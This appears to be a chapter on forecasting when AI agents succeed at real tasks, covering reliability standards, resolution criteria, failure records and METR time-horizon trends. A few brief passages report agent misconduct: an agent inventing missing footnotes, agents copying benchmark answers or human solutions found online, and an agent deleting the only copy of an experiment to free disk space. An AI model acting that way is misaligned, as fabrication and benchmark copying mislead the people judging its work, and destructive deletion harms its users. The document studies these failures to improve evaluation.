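A model's average success rate over many tasks doesn't determine how often it will succeed on every repeated attempt. Artificial Analysis ran each model five times on 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents (*Announcing AA-AnalystAgent*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both got 64% right on a single attempt. If every question had been equally hard for them, each would have answered about 11% correctly all five times. Opus 5 did so on 54% and Gemini on 41%, because each model almost always got some questions right and almost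 always got others wrong.

Gemini got 81% of the questions right at least once, so its result varied between attempts on 40% of all the questions. A forecaster who tried one of those questions once would have learned little. As Artificial Analysis points out, a person still has to check an answer that is right only by luck, and the agent was supposed to save that work.

The choice of measure also changes which system ranks first. On the current leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate of success on all five attempts, at 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small has the highest success rate on a single attempt, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini has the highest rate of at least one success in five attempts, at 91.3%.

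To see how the required reliability affects a forecast date, suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent's success rate on some task reaches 50% in July 2027 and its odds of success double every six months.

| Pass standard | Success rate needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds half the time | 50% | July 2027 |
| Five runs in a row succeed half the time | 87% | November 2028 |
| 19 runs in 20 succeed | 95% | August 2029 |
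| 99 runs in 100 succeed | 99% | October 2030 |

The task and the rate of progress are the same in every row, but the dates span more than three years.

A completion date is especially sensitive to luck, because it is the first date on which any available system meets the standard. If ten people each try a system with a 20% success rate, the group has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Requiring four successes out of five is a reasonable compromise for office work. A system with a 50% success rate would pass that test 19% of the time, one with 70% would pass 53% of the time, and one with 90% would pass 92% of the time.

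### What to fix in writing

Two readers could settle Ho's forecasts differently because his wording was loose. His "first try" at the article included two rounds of comments, so he would be judging a third draft. A reader who sees only "first try" will expect an AI to write the article without help by the median date.

Elsewhere in his piece for Epoch AI, he allows "a few rounds" instead of two and requires an article he would "really like". He also does not say whether his mid-2028 median for publishing still allows the agent to work very slowly.

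Before the first trial, the forecaster should write down:

- **Materials and access.** List the files, accounts and background information the agent gets, and keep the exact request.
- **Tools and instructions.** OpenAI raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and formatting, so a forecaster who rewrites the prompt halfway through is running a different test.
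- **Time and money.** On Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.8% at about $60 per task and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 73% at $1.32, according to Tabletowo. A $10 limit would exclude one of two systems with almost the same score.
- **Feedback.** State the number of rounds, the number of comments in each, and what happens if the agent asks a question.
- **Judges.** Say who they are and how to settle a disagreement. AI judges have biases of their own, so people should make the final decision.
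- **Available systems.** Decide whether a model open only to selected customers counts, and what to do when a product passes some requests to another model. The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard left out nine of Fable 5.2's tasks for that reason, IBTimes UK reported.

### A model resolution statement

The following statement covers the Substack half of Ho's publishing task. It defines a completion date, so a forecaster can assign any probability to any date without rewriting the statement. The limits in it are only suggestions.

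The **completion date** is the first day on which a single available AI system turns five finished Google Docs articles into Substack drafts and at least four of the drafts pass every condition below.

**Materials.** The organiser draws five articles at random from a publisher's archive. Each has 1,000 to 3,000 words, at least five footnotes, two images and one table. The agent gets the document, the image files, a one-page style guide and a Substack test account with no subscribers or earlier posts. The organiser writes one instruction before the first run and uses it for all five articles.

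The agent may use any tools that come with the product, but nobody builds software specially for the trial. The agent has two hours and $20 per article.

**Feedback.** The agent receives no feedback on its work. A person may log in and approve requests for access. If the agent asks anything else, the person replies only "Use your judgement." The system may make several drafts and choose between them, but a person may not choose for it.

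**Conditions for a pass.**

1. The draft contains all the text of the original, in order, with the same headings, links, bold and italics, and no added text.
2. Every footnote uses Substack's footnote feature, has the original wording and is attached to the right place in the text.
3. Every image and table is legible and in the right place. Tables may be images.
4. The agent has not published or emailed the draft, or changed the original document.

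Two judges work separately, without knowing which system made the drafts. They compare each draft with the original using only these four conditions. If they disagree about a draft, a third person decides.

The agent gets one run per article, and its first deliverable counts. The organiser repeats a run only if Google Docs or Substack goes down. Each system gets one set of five articles every three months, so that nobody can keep rerunning a system until it succeeds by chance.

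An **available system** is any product or model that any member of the public can buy or download on the day of the trial, including any other models the product sends requests to. Previews for selected customers do not count.

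## Running the trial and recording failures

Once the pass standard is written down, the forecaster can have an AI system attempt the task. Most attempts at a task worth forecasting will fail, and the forecast date will depend largely on how they fail. A note such as "the AI couldn't do it" is of little use to someone checking a year later whether a newer system has overcome the obstacle.

### The trial and its record

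Starting from a task that someone has already completed gives the forecaster a good version to compare with. Before the run, the forecaster lists the mistakes a careless worker would make. The agent then starts a fresh session with the materials and the prompt, and gets no help beyond what the standard allows. The forecaster saves the deliverable and the log of the agent's messages and actions, and times the prompting, checking and repair separately.

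If the deliverable cites web pages, the forecaster should save those too. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents do 77 everyday digital tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips, and checked the agents' claims against the live pages they cited. When the researchers judged the same deliverables again 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69% to 61%, only because the web had changed.

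The table lists the fields of a failure record, filled in as far as possible from Ho's account of posting an article to Substack.

| Field | Ho's trial with ChatGPT Atlas |
|---|---|
| System and version | ChatGPT Atlas, version not stated |
| Scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions) | Atlas's own browser agent |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | Not stated |
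| Materials | The finished Google Doc and access to Substack |
| Prompt | Described in outline |
| Time | Part of the 30 to 60 minutes Ho gave the whole task |
| Cost | Not stated |
| Furthest step reached | Main text copied into Substack |
| First unrecoverable error | Some footnotes missing, the rest invented |
| Human minutes needed to repair | Not stated |
| Does repair beat starting again? | Not stated |

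The gaps are understandable in a newsletter article, but anyone who repeats the trial in 2027 and gets further won't know how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from a different prompt or setting.

### The first unrecoverable error

The last error in a log is often a consequence of an earlier one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one.

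Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, marked every failure in a run, then picked the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. In one run, the agent recovered from an early problem by switching from its web browser to its file reader, but later failed for good after a mistake about a file it had made up. Reading a run this way took 20 to 24 minutes on average.

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. Ho's newsletter article had none either, because it failed through an accumulation of small faults. In such cases, the forecaster should write "gradual" in the field and list the main faults.

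### Repairing or starting again

Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the time it takes to try a model once and redo the work if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the time a person needs to review the result, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the person would need to do the task alone. On GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes, and w was 39% if only outright wins count as good enough. The expected time, M + R + (1 − w)H, is then about 360 minutes, 11% less than the person would need alone. If w were below about 28%, trying the model first would lose time on average.

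The formula assumes that the person throws away every failed deliverable. If repairing one takes F minutes and F is less than H, then F replaces H and the saving grows. For Ho's newsletter article, F was larger than H, since he would rather have started again. Repair time is worth recording because it can show progress that a pass-or-fail result does not. An agent whose drafts need 20 minutes of repair is much closer to first-try success than one whose drafts need 90, although both fail.

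### Six causes that imply different dates

Two runs can fail at the same step for reasons that imply very different dates.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The run still fails with full information, working tools and a better prompt | Better models |
| Missing context | The run succeeds once the agent has a fact or example it lacked | Whether the question lets the agent have it |
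| Missing access or tools | The agent can't log in, open a file or press a button | New products and permissions |
| Weak prompting | A clearer request fixes the problem | Perhaps nothing, as the completion date may already have passed |
| Safety refusal | The agent declines, or a filter stops it | The developer's policy, which may loosen or tighten |
| Unreliability | The same set-up works on some runs | How many successes the pass standard requires |

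Barke and colleagues sorted failures into nine causes, four of which lie mostly outside the model: the user left out information, no tool existed for the action, a safety policy or access restriction blocked the agent, or a system was unreachable. These four account for about a quarter of their 170 failed runs. A forecaster who attributed all 170 to a lack of model ability would wait for better models even though some of the tasks needed only access, such as a password.

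The forecaster can tell the possible causes of a failure apart by rerunning the task with one change at a time. They should also repeat the original set-up, because a success after a change may be luck.

### Ho's failures by cause

Epoch AI's account of Ho's trials has enough detail for a rough classification.

| Failure | Likeliest cause | A rerun that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| GATE page: projections far from the real model's | Missing ability | Tell the agent to match its graphs to the published ones before it finishes |
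| GATE page: no mode for comparing assumptions | Weak prompting | Name the mode in the request |
| Article: no graphs or links in the first draft | Weak prompting | Ho's comments served as the test, and the next drafts had both |
| Article: unsupported explanation of the Cybench result | Missing ability, perhaps also missing context | Supply the reasons that respondents gave |
| Article: stiff prose and new faults after forty comments | Missing ability, plus missing context about Ho's taste | Supply several of his drafts with his own edits |
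| Posting: Claude reports that the File menu didn't open | Missing access or tools | Supply the article as a file |
| Posting: Atlas gets stuck on the open tabs, then gets past them | Unreliability | Repeat the run five times |
| Posting: Atlas invents footnotes | Missing ability, unless it couldn't read the notes | Paste the notes into the prompt |

None of the failures was a safety refusal. The cursor over the publish button did not make the run fail, but near misses like that belong in the record because they affect whether people would let the agent do the task unsupervised.

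The classification gives some reason to question the order of Ho's dates. He expected AI to manage the web page before the posting. But part of the trouble with posting came from working through a browser, and using an exported file might fix that without a better model, while the GATE simulation probably needed a better model. If the question allows an exported file, posting could well come first. The main reason to doubt this is the invented footnotes.

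### How much a failure proves

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no success:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, so many failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

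| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

One failure rules out almost nothing. It takes five in a row to rule out a system that succeeds half the time.

The bound applies only to the set-up tested. Ten runs with the same bad prompt will probably fail for the same reason, and they show little about what a good prompt would do. The results on spreadsheet questions showed that a model can be almost always right on one item and almost always wrong on the next, so ten runs on one article may also mislead. It is better to spread them over several.

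The formula also doesn't account for how the runs failed, so a draft with one misplaced footnote counts the same as a run that never opened the document. When there are only a few runs, a forecaster can usually learn more from the log than from the count of failures. Ho's two failed attempts with Atlas leave an upper bound of 78% on the success rate, but he had good reason to think success was far off because he had watched the agent make up footnotes.

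### Code that passes its tests

A forecaster who relies on an automatic check can miss failures. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which were hidden from the agent, 38% of the time.

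METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found that none could be merged into the project as delivered. They estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the four submissions that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong despite passing. When a 78-minute job needs 42 minutes of repair, delegating it saves time only if prompting and reviewing take less than 36 minutes.

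The sample was tiny, the repair times were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR also excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that similarly copied answers from public copies of the benchmark. Forecasters should therefore read the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

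A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used actual maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project. Four of them reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 tasks, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

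METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can. That caveat matters less for a forecast of first-try success. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the work their own projects had once accepted, so a single rejection may reflect the judge as much as the AI. The record should therefore include the judge's reasons.

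### Failures that are harder to see

The same problem appears in office work. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each several weeks long. The facts an agent needs are spread across nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the files contradict each other. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. Newer models have since outperformed it.

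Weaker models mostly failed in obvious ways. They missed relevant files, submitted unusable work, or submitted nothing. Stronger models "fail more quietly", according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. They more often missed a requirement, sometimes one that appeared only in the source files.

Huang and colleagues found a similar shift. About 7% of runs by cheap models produced no valid output file, compared with 0.3% for the strongest models. The strong models' most common research fault was claiming more than the cited page supported. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed that a bookstore reward customers for referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the thank-you.

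A reviewer can notice a missing file in seconds. To catch the bookstore error, they have to open the source and compare it with the claim, and to catch a missed requirement, they may have to read the emails the agent read. A failed deliverable sometimes contains the right answer. *DeliverBench* (2026) describes a project in which the agent wrote a note correcting a payment amount but left the old amount in the schedule that people would use.

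Checking how a run ends does not help much either. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. They also asked six leading AI models to find the first mistake in each run, and the best found it in less than a third of them. A small model they trained for this task did better. Some runs that passed had also done damage. In one, the agent freed space on a full disk by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

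Checking takes longer as models improve, at least until their errors become rare enough to ignore. A forecaster who spends the same five minutes checking every deliverable will miss a larger share of the errors with each new model, and will tend to record completion dates that are too early. The easiest way to guard against this is to list likely mistakes before the run.

### The better user

When a system fails a task, someone can always object that a more skilled user would have got it to succeed. Researchers call the work of getting the best out of a model "elicitation". UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives carefully written prompts and access to external tools as examples.

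Good evidence supports the objection. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same questions with three scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 13% in Qwen Code, although Codex also ran at a higher effort setting. Raising GPT-6 Sol's effort setting from lowest to highest increased its pass rate from 30% to 45%, at five times the cost. Prompts can matter too. One prompt raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval and eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

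But extra effort does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two specialised scaffolds with METR's simpler ones and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, barely changed the result. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks. A forecaster should therefore rule out faults in the test before attributing a failure to the model or the user.

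Nobody can prove that every user would have failed, so a forecast shouldn't depend on proving it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't state the conditions used to elicit them is only a claim about a testing configuration. The forecaster can record the effort spent and forecast for a stated level of effort. Ho's dates, for example, are best read as dates for a busy user who spends up to an hour on the task.

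A forecaster who wants to know how much effort matters can give two dates, each assuming a different level of effort. The first might allow an hour of preparation, ordinary products and $20, while the second might allow two working days, custom software and $500. Later trials have to keep to the same limits, or the forecaster will mistake growing skill with prompts for progress in AI. The second date may matter less in practice because the preparation takes time. If posting an article by hand takes two hours, two eight-hour days of preparation save time only after eight articles, and later if someone still has to check the footnotes.

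## Dating a task from a measured trend

A failure record shows how far an AI system got with a task, but predicting when AI will succeed also requires some idea of how fast it is improving at that kind of work. For two of his three tasks, Ho could use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. If time horizons grow steadily, a forecaster can work out when they will reach the length of a given task.

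### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Recognising which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longer tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours.

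The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. With p for the predicted success rate, h for the horizon and β for the steepness of the fall, it is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).
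4. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so the fitted value of h is the 50% time horizon.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. In the 2025 paper, horizons ranged from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. They had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent takes. An agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would. If an agent has a two-hour horizon, its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

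If a forecaster knows only a task's length, they should put the chance that AI can do it at about even when the horizon reaches that length. The date when that happens is a reasonable first guess at the median, and the forecaster should adjust it for anything else they know about the task.

### The measurements in 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks. Horizons on these tasks had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Part of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

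Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to find the limit of its ability. METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated in a progress report that month. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

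The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

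In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a researcher outside METR, tested how much the trend depends on the method by allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them all by a factor of 2.3.

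This partly answers Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. A biased sample mainly distorts the level of the horizons. It would distort their growth only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, for example if stronger programmers had attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the bias differed in this way.

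Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

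### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the horizon is h₀ today and doubles r times a year. After t years it will be

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(rt)

Setting h(t) equal to L, the length of the task, and solving for t gives the waiting time:

waiting time = log₂(L/h₀) / r

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed, and dividing by r turns them into years.

For the GATE web page, Ho used a current time horizon of about 6 hours, between Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 and GPT-5.2's 6.6, and a rate of two doublings a year. METR corrected an error in its calculations a month later, but GPT-5.2's horizon was still about 6 hours in Lee's figures from April. A 24-hour task is two doublings away, or 1.0 year. A 40-hour task is log₂(40/6) = 2.7 doublings away, or about 1.4 years.

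The choice of growth rate matters a good deal. The table starts from 6 hours in early February 2026, when Ho wrote.

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Horizon reaches 24 hours | Horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (METR's 2025 paper) | 1.8 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| 183 days (Ho) | 2 | February 2027 | June 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 2.8 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
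| 89 days (models since 2024) | 4.1 | August 2026 | October 2026 |

Using the fastest rate for every kind of work would be risky. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

An error in the starting horizon also moves the date. If the measured horizon is 2.3 times the true one, the wait at Ho's rate grows by log₂(2.3)/2 years, or about seven months. The same error moves the date less when r is larger, because faster growth makes up the difference sooner.

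### A day of work is eight hours

The hours in the formula are working hours, so a 24-hour task takes a person three working days. Kwa and colleagues also use working hours, treating a month as 167 hours.

Confusing 24-hour days with working days can shift a forecast by most of a year. Ho's horizon of about a day for the end of 2026 came from doubling 6 hours twice, so it means about 24 hours. A reader who treats both that day and the several days he guessed for the GATE page as working days will think that AI still has to improve three- to fivefold after December 2026. At two doublings a year, that would take another 10 to 14 months, which puts the date between October 2027 and February 2028.

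In consistent units, three to five working days are 24 to 40 hours, and the trend reaches that range between February and June 2027. Ho's median was late 2027 or early 2028, the same as the result of the mistaken calculation. The match may well be a coincidence, because he had other reasons for expecting a delay.

### Why Ho gave only 10%

If the horizon is 24 hours at the end of 2026, a 24-hour task has a 50% chance of success by definition, and METR's curve gives a 40-hour task about 39%. The 39% figure assumes a steepness of β = 0.86, which makes the task length for 80% success a fifth of the length for 50%, about what Kwa and colleagues found. Ho gave 10%, much lower than the trend alone would justify.

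METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who have the relevant skills but have never seen the project before. When METR tried tasks from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Ho's "several days" was for someone who already knew the GATE paper and could play with the finished page. A newcomer might need twice as long, which would add one doubling, or six months at his rate. A forecaster should therefore ask how long a capable new hire would take, since estimates based on the forecaster's own speed will give dates that are too early.

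METR's tasks are also cleaner than Ho's. They come with full instructions and a program that checks the answer, whereas the GATE page had to be as good as the published one. METR reviewed agents' code that had passed automatic tests and found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. Such tests could easily miss the unstable calculations and hidden bugs that worried Ho.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. If that holds more widely, messiness delays the date by a fixed amount without slowing progress, and a forecaster can allow for it by treating the task as longer than it is. The trend reaches tasks of about 80 hours in late 2027, Ho's median date,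 so he in effect doubled or tripled his own estimate of the task's length.

Even for an 80-hour task, though, METR's curve gives about a 26% chance of success by the end of 2026. The rest of the gap is probably because Ho had just watched an agent get the economic model badly wrong. The curve averages over all tasks of a given length, including some that are easy for AI, and the failure gave him reason to think his task was not one of those.

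### Posting an article

Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Epoch AI observes that a horizon based on chess would have been absurdly long by the 1990s. METR found that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a forecast for posting an article has to start from a shorter horizon, but it can use the same growth rate.

Ho's example was a five-hour software horizon, which comes to 7.5 minutes when divided by 40 and 3 minutes when divided by 100. Posting an article takes him about two hours.

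| Computer-use horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 120 minutes | Wait at two doublings a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 4.0 | 2.0 years | February 2028 |
| 3 minutes | 5.3 | 2.7 years | October 2028 |

Ho does not show this calculation, but his median of mid-2028 falls in the middle of the range. By the end of 2026, two doublings would bring the horizon to between 12 and 30 minutes. If the curve for computer use is as steep as the one for software, a two-hour task would have a 12% to 23% chance, compared with Ho's 10%.

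The trend is a less reliable guide here than it was for the web page because this task is far outside the measured range. Epoch AI puts the median human time for tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer use, at about 112 seconds. Posting an article takes a person more than 60 times as long.

Two hours may also overstate how hard the task is. METR measures work that can't easily be divided, and it would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of posting an article is repetitive in this way. Adding the twentieth footnote is no harder than adding the first, so an agent that can reliably add one may be closer to finishing the task than the formula suggests. If the effective length is 30 minutes, the dates become a year earlier, between February and October 2027.

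On the other hand, Ho is quick at this because he has done it many times. A new colleague who had never used Epoch's website code might need four hours, which would make the dates six months later. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would make the early doublings come sooner, but only if it also exists for computer-use tasks. Their data covered only software.

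### The price of reliability

Anyone who needs an 80% success rate has to wait longer than someone who needs 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate. If the factor is five, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doubling times after the 50% horizon does. For the 40-hour version of Ho's web page, that moves the date from June 2027 to August 2028.

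Toby Ord suggested a simpler rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. If it gets through an hour's work half the time, it will get through two hours a quarter of the time and three hours an eighth of the time. For a task of length t, the success rate is

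p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon and reaches a given length only 1.6 doublings later. The success rate on the 40-hour task would then reach 80% in April 2028, four months earlier than with METR's curve.

| Success rate wanted | METR's curve: horizon shorter by | Extra wait | Ord's rule: horizon shorter by | Extra wait |
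|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 1.2 years | 3 times | 0.8 years |
| 90% | 13 times | 1.8 years | 7 times | 1.4 years |
| 95% | 31 times | 2.5 years | 14 times | 1.9 years |

The waits assume two doublings a year. The bottom row is a guess under either rule, because METR says it has too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at such high success rates.

Ord has since dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer view that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Later analyses replaced his formula with a Weibull curve, p = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes during a task. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original rule, and a lower κ means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. One analysis found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models,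 which make the 80% horizon 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's figure of four to six times is within that range.

The falling failure rate may partly reflect a change in which tasks are still running. If every task has its own constant failure rate, agents fail the hard tasks early, and the runs still going after several hours are mostly on easy tasks. The average failure rate then drops even though the rate for each task stays the same. *Within-task hazards* argues that success rates on many different tasks cannot distinguish this effect from a real decline within each task, but repeated runs of the same task can. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will complete one particular task will learn more from five runs of that task than from a better formula for the average.

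### A much flatter curve

All these calculations assume that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that this assumption fails for much ordinary text-based work.

The MIT FutureTech group started from O\*NET's task descriptions and used GPT-4 to keep those where a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

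Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use. At that average, a task ten times as long had a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. On METR's curve, the same increase in length would cut success from 60% to about 17%.

The best models improved at a similar pace on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, rather than a crashing wave in which AI quickly goes from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding. If the pace holds, they expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

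Mertens and colleagues also calculated a doubling time for task length of 2.7 months, much shorter than METR's. But when the success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement in it greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At 80% success, the longest task the best models could handle never exceeded about five minutes during the period.

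For a single task, the choice of curve changes the forecast considerably:

| | METR's curve, two doublings a year | Mertens and colleagues' curve |
|---|---|---|
| How much later a task ten times as long reaches the same success rate | 20 months | 9 months |
| Time for one kind of task to go from 20% to 80% success | About 2.3 years | Seven or eight years |

With the steep curve, carefully measuring how long a task takes is worthwhile, because an error of a factor of two moves the forecast date by half a year. With the flat curve, a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, and the forecaster learns more from a trial. Progress is also slow enough that the date depends mostly on the success rate required. At the study's pace, AI would reach 80% success on 90-minute tasks in early 2027 but 90% only in about mid-2029.

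Writing is the part of Ho's work closest to the tasks in the study. In the group of occupations that includes the arts and media, workers accepted 57% of the answers, while Ho gave only a 5% chance of a usable article by the end of 2026. But the 57% includes answers that were barely sufficient, and Ho sometimes asked for an article better than his own. Only 27% of all answers in the study were better than an average worker's, and Ho is an experienced professional writer.

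### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks of a few seconds, which could make its curve look steeper, but excluding the shortest tasks barely changed the slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the Mertens curve, but their estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Fitting each model separately didn't produce slopes like METR's either.

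They think the kind of task is a more likely cause. METR mostly uses technical problems with a definite answer, while much office work has many acceptable answers. But their own results for computing and mathematical occupations were almost as flat as the average, so the subject of the work cannot be the main cause.

The difference in what the AI had to do seems a better explanation. In the MIT study, the prompt contained all the information needed, and the model replied with at most 700 words. It never had to open a file or recover from its own mistake. A worker can accept a short plan for a week-long project even though the AI has not done a week of work. METR's agents have to carry out the whole job, and an early mistake can ruin the later work.

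OpenAI's records of its own research work offer a useful check, because there agents attempt real tasks from start to finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of task:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From the 46% in October, METR's curve predicts 32% for tasks twice as long, and the flat curve predicts 44%. The actual figure was 35%. For March, METR's curve predicts 14% and the flat curve predicts 22%, and the actual figure was 13%. Agents doing complete jobs at OpenAI therefore become less reliable as tasks get longer, about as fast as METR's curve implies.

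Their growth is similar too. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

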